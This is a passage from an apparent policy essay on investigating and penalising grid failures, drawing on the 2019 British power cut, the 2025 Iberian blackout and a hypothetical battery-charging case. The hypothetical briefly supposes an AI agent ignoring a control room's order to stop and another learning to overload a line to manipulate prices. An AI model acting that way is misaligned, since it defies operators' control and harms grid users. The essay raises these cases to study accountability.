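| About 1 second | More small generators | 350–430 MW | Protection that reacts to rapidly falling frequency |
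| About 1 minute | Gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | High steam pressure |
| When frequency reached 49 Hz | More small generators | At least 200 MW | Probably protection set at 49 Hz |

The system operator held enough reserves for a sudden loss of 1,000 MW, but lost about 1,500 MW almost at once. The reserves stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, but later losses pushed it below 48.8 Hz. At that level, local network companies' equipment automatically cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. It disconnected 1.15 million customers, who were using 892 MW. About 550 MW of small generation seems to have been lost at the same time, so the national grid gained only about 350 MW. That was still enough for the frequency to recover, and it was back at 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike. All customers had power again within 45 minutes.

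### Trains with a limit of their own

The railway's main power supply mostly stayed on, but the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) describes how 29 trains run by Govia Thameslink Railway shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency falling below 49 Hz. Drivers restarted seven. The other 22 needed a technician with a laptop, and the company had too few technicians. Staff evacuated passengers from 30 trains, including some stuck behind the failed ones. Railways cancelled 371 services and cut short 220 more, and two of London's main stations closed for several hours, according to Bialek (2019).

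The number of trains affected is uncertain. A government committee counted 60 that shut down and said drivers restarted about half of them, according to an extract published by Resilience First (2019). The regulators' figure may leave out trains that recovered quickly.

Siemens, which built the trains, was partway through a software update. With the older version, a driver could clear the shutdown by resetting the battery. Siemens had realised that a driver might do this without knowing that a component was damaged, and so restore power to a dangerous fault. The newer version therefore required a technician. This made sense for a fault inside one train, but a low grid frequency reaches every train at once, and the update left 22 of them stuck. ORR concluded that the software had worked as designed, although nobody had explicitly intended the trains' collective response.

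### Two regulators, each with half the problem

Ofgem could act against the energy firms it licensed. Hornsea 1's operator accepted that the wind farm had failed to meet the Grid Code's requirement to stay connected after a fault. The wind farm's controls had shown the same instability ten minutes before the lightning strike, and its operator had planned a software update for 13 August. It installed the update on 10 August, the day after the strike. The system operator had relied heavily on the wind farm operator's own assurance that the site complied.

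The owners of Hornsea 1 and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million. Two local network companies paid £1.5 million between them for reconnecting customers before the system operator told them to. The total of £10.5 million, reported in Ofgem's *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut*, went to a voluntary redress scheme and was not a fine. Some of the firms disputed how far they had broken the rules, and Ofgem made no formal legal finding.

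Small generators mostly escaped enforcement, although Ofgem estimated that they lost 1,300 to 1,500 MW during the event, about as much as the two big plants together. Most of them didn't need a licence, and Ofgem couldn't establish which ones had disconnected or why, because local network companies often recorded generation only every half hour. Some generators may have had factory settings that their owners didn't know about.

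On the railway, ORR found no breach that would justify enforcement. The relevant standard lets the supply frequency fall to 47 Hz, but a note in it allows trains to disconnect below 49 Hz. Siemens agreed to write a patch so that the trains would no longer lock themselves out when the frequency dropped.

The grid's emergency scheme starts to cut off customers at 48.8 Hz, but these trains stopped at 49 Hz, so any event serious enough to trigger the scheme would already have stopped them. Each limit was acceptable under its own sector's rules, and neither regulator could change both. The shutdown even helped the grid slightly, because the trains stopped drawing power. Ofgem and ORR shared information and published their reports on the same day, but Ofgem noted that it had no formal powers outside energy. The agreed patch makes the trains recover faster but, as the regulators describe it, does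 not lower the frequency at which they stop.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. It was the first in Europe to result from a cascade of disconnections caused by high voltage, according to a European expert panel's final report, summarised in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

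Generators influence voltage through *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. A plant that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell by about 500 MW shortly after 12:32, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 high voltage disconnected a transformer near Granada, along with 355 MW of generation. Within 21 seconds, plants producing another 1,655 MW had disconnected. Each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained, much as in the second wave in Northern Virginia. Emergency schemes designed for a shortage of power cut off customers as intended but could not stop the cascade. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected.

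The expert panel on the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal identified no single cause. Some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required. Staff had to manually switch the equipment that lowers the grid's voltage, and about 42 per cent of that equipment's capacity was disconnected at 12:32. The panel's press slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), also report that many plants' protection settings departed from the rules or did not suit the system's needs.

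Following the rules would not have removed all the danger. Spain allowed the voltage on its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe has a limit of 420. Some power plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kilovolts, so the grid operator could lawfully let the voltage rise to the point where those plants were allowed to disconnect.

The formal scale for classifying incidents also missed the main problem. According to an extract from the final report reproduced by the blog gruizlegal (2026), voltage stayed more than 10 per cent above its reference value for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain officially had none before the collapse. A definition written for events that people manage can miss faster events between machines.

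### Records that came late or never existed

EU law requires an expert panel to investigate any blackout of this size. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists panel members from grid companies, their regional coordination centres and energy regulators. Experts from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies that the blackout had not affected led the panel. It had a legal duty to investigate but depended on others to get data from Spanish generators and local networks.

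A month after the blackout, some of those firms were still withholding data, citing confidentiality. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, promised to keep the data confidential and asked for the government's help in a letter to the Spanish energy minister, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025). Collection took five months and about 150 formal requests, according to Lusa (2025). ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that Portuguese and French grid companies delivered their data on time.

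The panel could not determine why certain plants had disconnected, because their owners said they had no fault recordings, according to passages of the final report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Many events also happened within moments of each other, and some devices' clocks did not agree closely enough to establish the order.

Without a recording, a regulator can't easily prove that a plant disconnected too early, so a firm can benefit from failing to keep one. Regulators therefore need to penalise poor record-keeping as a separate breach. The panel recommended a permanent data-sharing framework under which firms would supply standard records within 24 hours of a major event.

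### Who was to blame in Spain

The arguments began before the panel had finished. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, stressed that it had planned the day assuming every power plant would meet its obligations. The government's report the same month described many causes but faulted the operator's planning, according to Agence Europe's *Blackout on Iberian peninsula*. A member of a parliamentary inquiry told a hearing recorded by the Congreso de los Diputados that companies including Iberdrola had warned the operator about unusual voltages in the days before the blackout and that morning. A year later, Red Eléctrica (2026) still insisted that it had not failed and pointed to one particular plant.

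These positions are partly compatible. If a plant disconnected at a voltage the rules required it to tolerate, its owner broke a rule. The operator may still have been wrong to rely on perfect compliance when it had little voltage control to spare.

The panel left liability to national authorities. On 17 April 2026, Spain's regulator, CNMC, opened penalty proceedings against Red Eléctrica and in 19 cases involving power plants, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). After more cases were opened, Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* counted 56, three of them alleging "very serious" offences by Red Eléctrica and the operators of nuclear plants. The nuclear industry's association replied that its members' cases were unrelated to the blackout. It may be right about some of them,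 since the CNMC says that opening a case doesn't mean a firm caused the power cut, according to Renovables Verdes' *The CNMC increases the number of sanctioning proceedings for the electricity blackout*.

Fines can reach €60 million for the most serious offences. The ceiling for minor ones is €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The first proposed fines, reported on 3 December 2026, came 19 months after the blackout and were for minor offences. The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

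The CNMC has moved faster when using incentive payments. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that the CNMC cut the operator's payment for 2025 by 84 per cent because of its forecasting errors and heavy use of gas plants to stabilise the grid. A regulator can tie such a payment to measured results, so it does not have to prove who caused what.

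### Separating causes from blame

Aviation and rail keep the two kinds of inquiry further apart. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not assign blame. EU and British law apply the same principle to rail. The US National Transportation Safety Board can still subpoena witnesses and records, and Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch can require people to answer questions.

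In return, the law limits how others may use some of what investigators find. Lawyers can't use the American board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and EU law restricts access to cockpit recordings and witness statements. Police and regulators can still build cases from other evidence. The German bureau blamed nobody for the Überlingen collision, for example, but a Swiss court later convicted four employees of the air traffic company.

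Grid investigations are less separate from enforcement. FERC and NERC each investigate failures and penalise firms, and Ofgem did the two at once in 2019. The European panel assigned no responsibility, but three experts from the CNMC and one from Red Eléctrica sat on it. They knew the Spanish grid, but the CNMC was also working on its own investigations in parallel, as it told parliament, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados. Their presence may also have made generators more cautious about what they handed over, although ENTSO-E reported only confidentiality as a reason.

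A separate investigator would be especially useful for AI agents, because finding out how two rivals' agents interacted requires access to both firms' strategies and code. Firms would be more willing to disclose these to a body that can't fine them and must keep trade secrets confidential. But like other accident investigators, this body could probably only recommend changes, as the Iberian panel did.

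### What a breach can cost

The table compares powers over the grid. It leaves out market manipulation, for which EU law requires countries to allow fines of at least 15 per cent of a company's turnover.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates a major failure | FERC and NERC | Expert panel for causes, national regulators for breaches | Ofgem, using the system operator's report and its own evidence |
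| Power to get data | FERC can subpoena it; NERC can require it from registered firms | National regulators can demand it; the panel relies heavily on grid companies and governments | Ofgem can demand it when it suspects a licensed firm of a breach |
| Largest fine for breaking a technical rule | Over $1.5 million per violation per day | Varies by country; €60 million in Spain | 10 per cent of a licensed firm's turnover |

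The American penalty limit applies per day, so the maximum is much higher for a wrong setting left in place than for an error that lasts a second. If a battery kept an illegal setting for a year and FERC counted each day as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would exceed $540 million. Actual penalties are far lower because the law requires them to reflect how serious the breach was and what the firm did to fix it.

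FERC and NERC have divided blame for a shared failure before. In September 2011, a utility in Arizona lost a line, and the power shifted onto its neighbours' networks and overloaded them. About 2.7 million customers lost power. FERC and NERC later reached settlements with several organisations, with penalties from $650,000 to $16 million. They could penalise these organisations because the standards already required grid organisations to consider how events on neighbouring networks might affect their own. NERC had no such standard to apply to the data centres in Virginia.

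### Two agents and one line

Suppose a line into a town can carry 100 MW and is carrying 50 MW to homes at 2 a.m. Two rival firms each own a battery in the town, battery A and battery B. Each battery may charge at up to 40 MW and increase its demand by up to 2 MW a second, but only if the grid company's published figure shows enough spare capacity when charging starts. The price of power drops, and both firms' AI agents react.

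| Time | Event | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | The grid company publishes 50 MW of spare capacity | Its publication log |
| 2:00:01 | Both agents read the figure and choose to charge at 40 MW | Each agent's log of inputs and decisions |
| 2:00:05 | Both batteries start charging | Meters at their connections |
| 2:00:18 | Their combined demand passes 50 MW | The same meters, if their clocks agree |
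| 2:00:25 | The line is carrying 130 MW | A sensor on the line |
| 2:05:00 | Protection disconnects the line and the homes lose power | The protective device's fault record |

Neither battery owner has broken the terms of its permission. Without A's action, the line would have carried 90 MW and stayed in service, and the same is true of B's. Each firm can therefore truthfully say that the other's action was necessary for the failure. An investigator could attribute 15 MW of the 30 MW overload to each firm, but that would not show that anyone broke a rule.

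The grid company is the most likely to be in breach. It let both agents rely on the same 50 MW, and its control room had more than four minutes to order one of them to stop. Whether that is unlawful depends on its licence. Grid companies routinely grant more capacity than a line can carry, because customers rarely all use their full share at the same time.

The logs could change the answer. If the control room ordered B to stop and B's agent carried on, B's owner probably broke a duty to follow instructions. If A's records showed that its agent had learned to overload the line because this raised the price paid to another of A's plants, the regulator might have a manipulation case, though FERC would still have to prove at least recklessness. A shared software supplier would be hard to hold liable, since even in Australia it is liable only if a client commits a breach.

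Clock errors could also lead investigators to blame the wrong firm. Suppose the permissions gave priority to whichever battery started first, and A started 0.4 seconds before B. If one meter's clock were off by half a second, B could appear to have started first.

Each firm using a learning agent would also have to keep the exact version that made the decision and the data it received. Investigators could then replay the night with one input changed, such as a warning that the other battery was about to start. A language model's written explanation would be weaker evidence, because it may not match what produced the decision.

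If all the logs confirm that both agents stayed within their limits, the regulator generally can't fine either owner for conduct that its rules allowed. But the grid company could still reduce the danger by lowering both batteries' limits to 25 MW the same morning, if their contracts permit it. The Australian system operator similarly restricted five solar farms before anyone had found a breach.

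The lasting fix is a rule that makes future cases easy to decide. Regulators could require agents to reserve capacity before using it, as drone services already do with airspace. If 50 MW were available and operator A reserved 40 MW, the system would reject operator B's request for another 40 MW. If B's agent charged at 40 MW anyway, the reservation record and readings from one meter would prove the breach.

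A broad duty on every operator not to endanger the system would let a regulator penalise failures that nobody had foreseen. But B's owner could fairly say that such a duty didn't make clear how fast B could charge at 2:00:01. B would have had to charge at 25 MW to leave room for one unseen rival, or at 10 MW to leave room for four. A broad duty works better once a firm has had a warning, such as the instability at Hornsea 1 ten minutes before the lightning strike.

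### When one of the agents belongs to a railway

Suppose battery B were instead a depot where a railway charges battery-powered trains. In Britain, Ofgem could investigate the grid company and, if it held a licence, the owner of battery A. Ofgem would have little direct power over the railway, which would answer to the grid company under its connection contract. ORR could examine whether the depot was safe, but rail rules would not normally cover overloading a town's power line. Each regulator might end its inquiry without finding a breach, much as ORR did in 2019.

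The simplest remedy is to write matching limits into both sectors' rules before anything fails. Trains would have to be allowed to shut down only at a frequency some margin below the one at which the grid begins to cut off customers. Somebody also has to look for such mismatches. In Britain, a committee of government, regulators and industry plans for energy emergencies, and it reviewed the 2019 power cut across several sectors. The European panel on the Iberian blackout had 49 members but none from a transport authority, even though the blackout disrupted trains and traffic signals.

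Regulators also need a way to share cases, as they already do under British competition law. Ofgem and ORR can both enforce that law in their own sectors alongside the national competition authority, and regulations determine which of them takes a case and allow them to transfer it. A similar arrangement for technical failures could name a lead investigator and let it demand logs from firms in either sector, while each regulator kept the power to penalise firms in its own sector.
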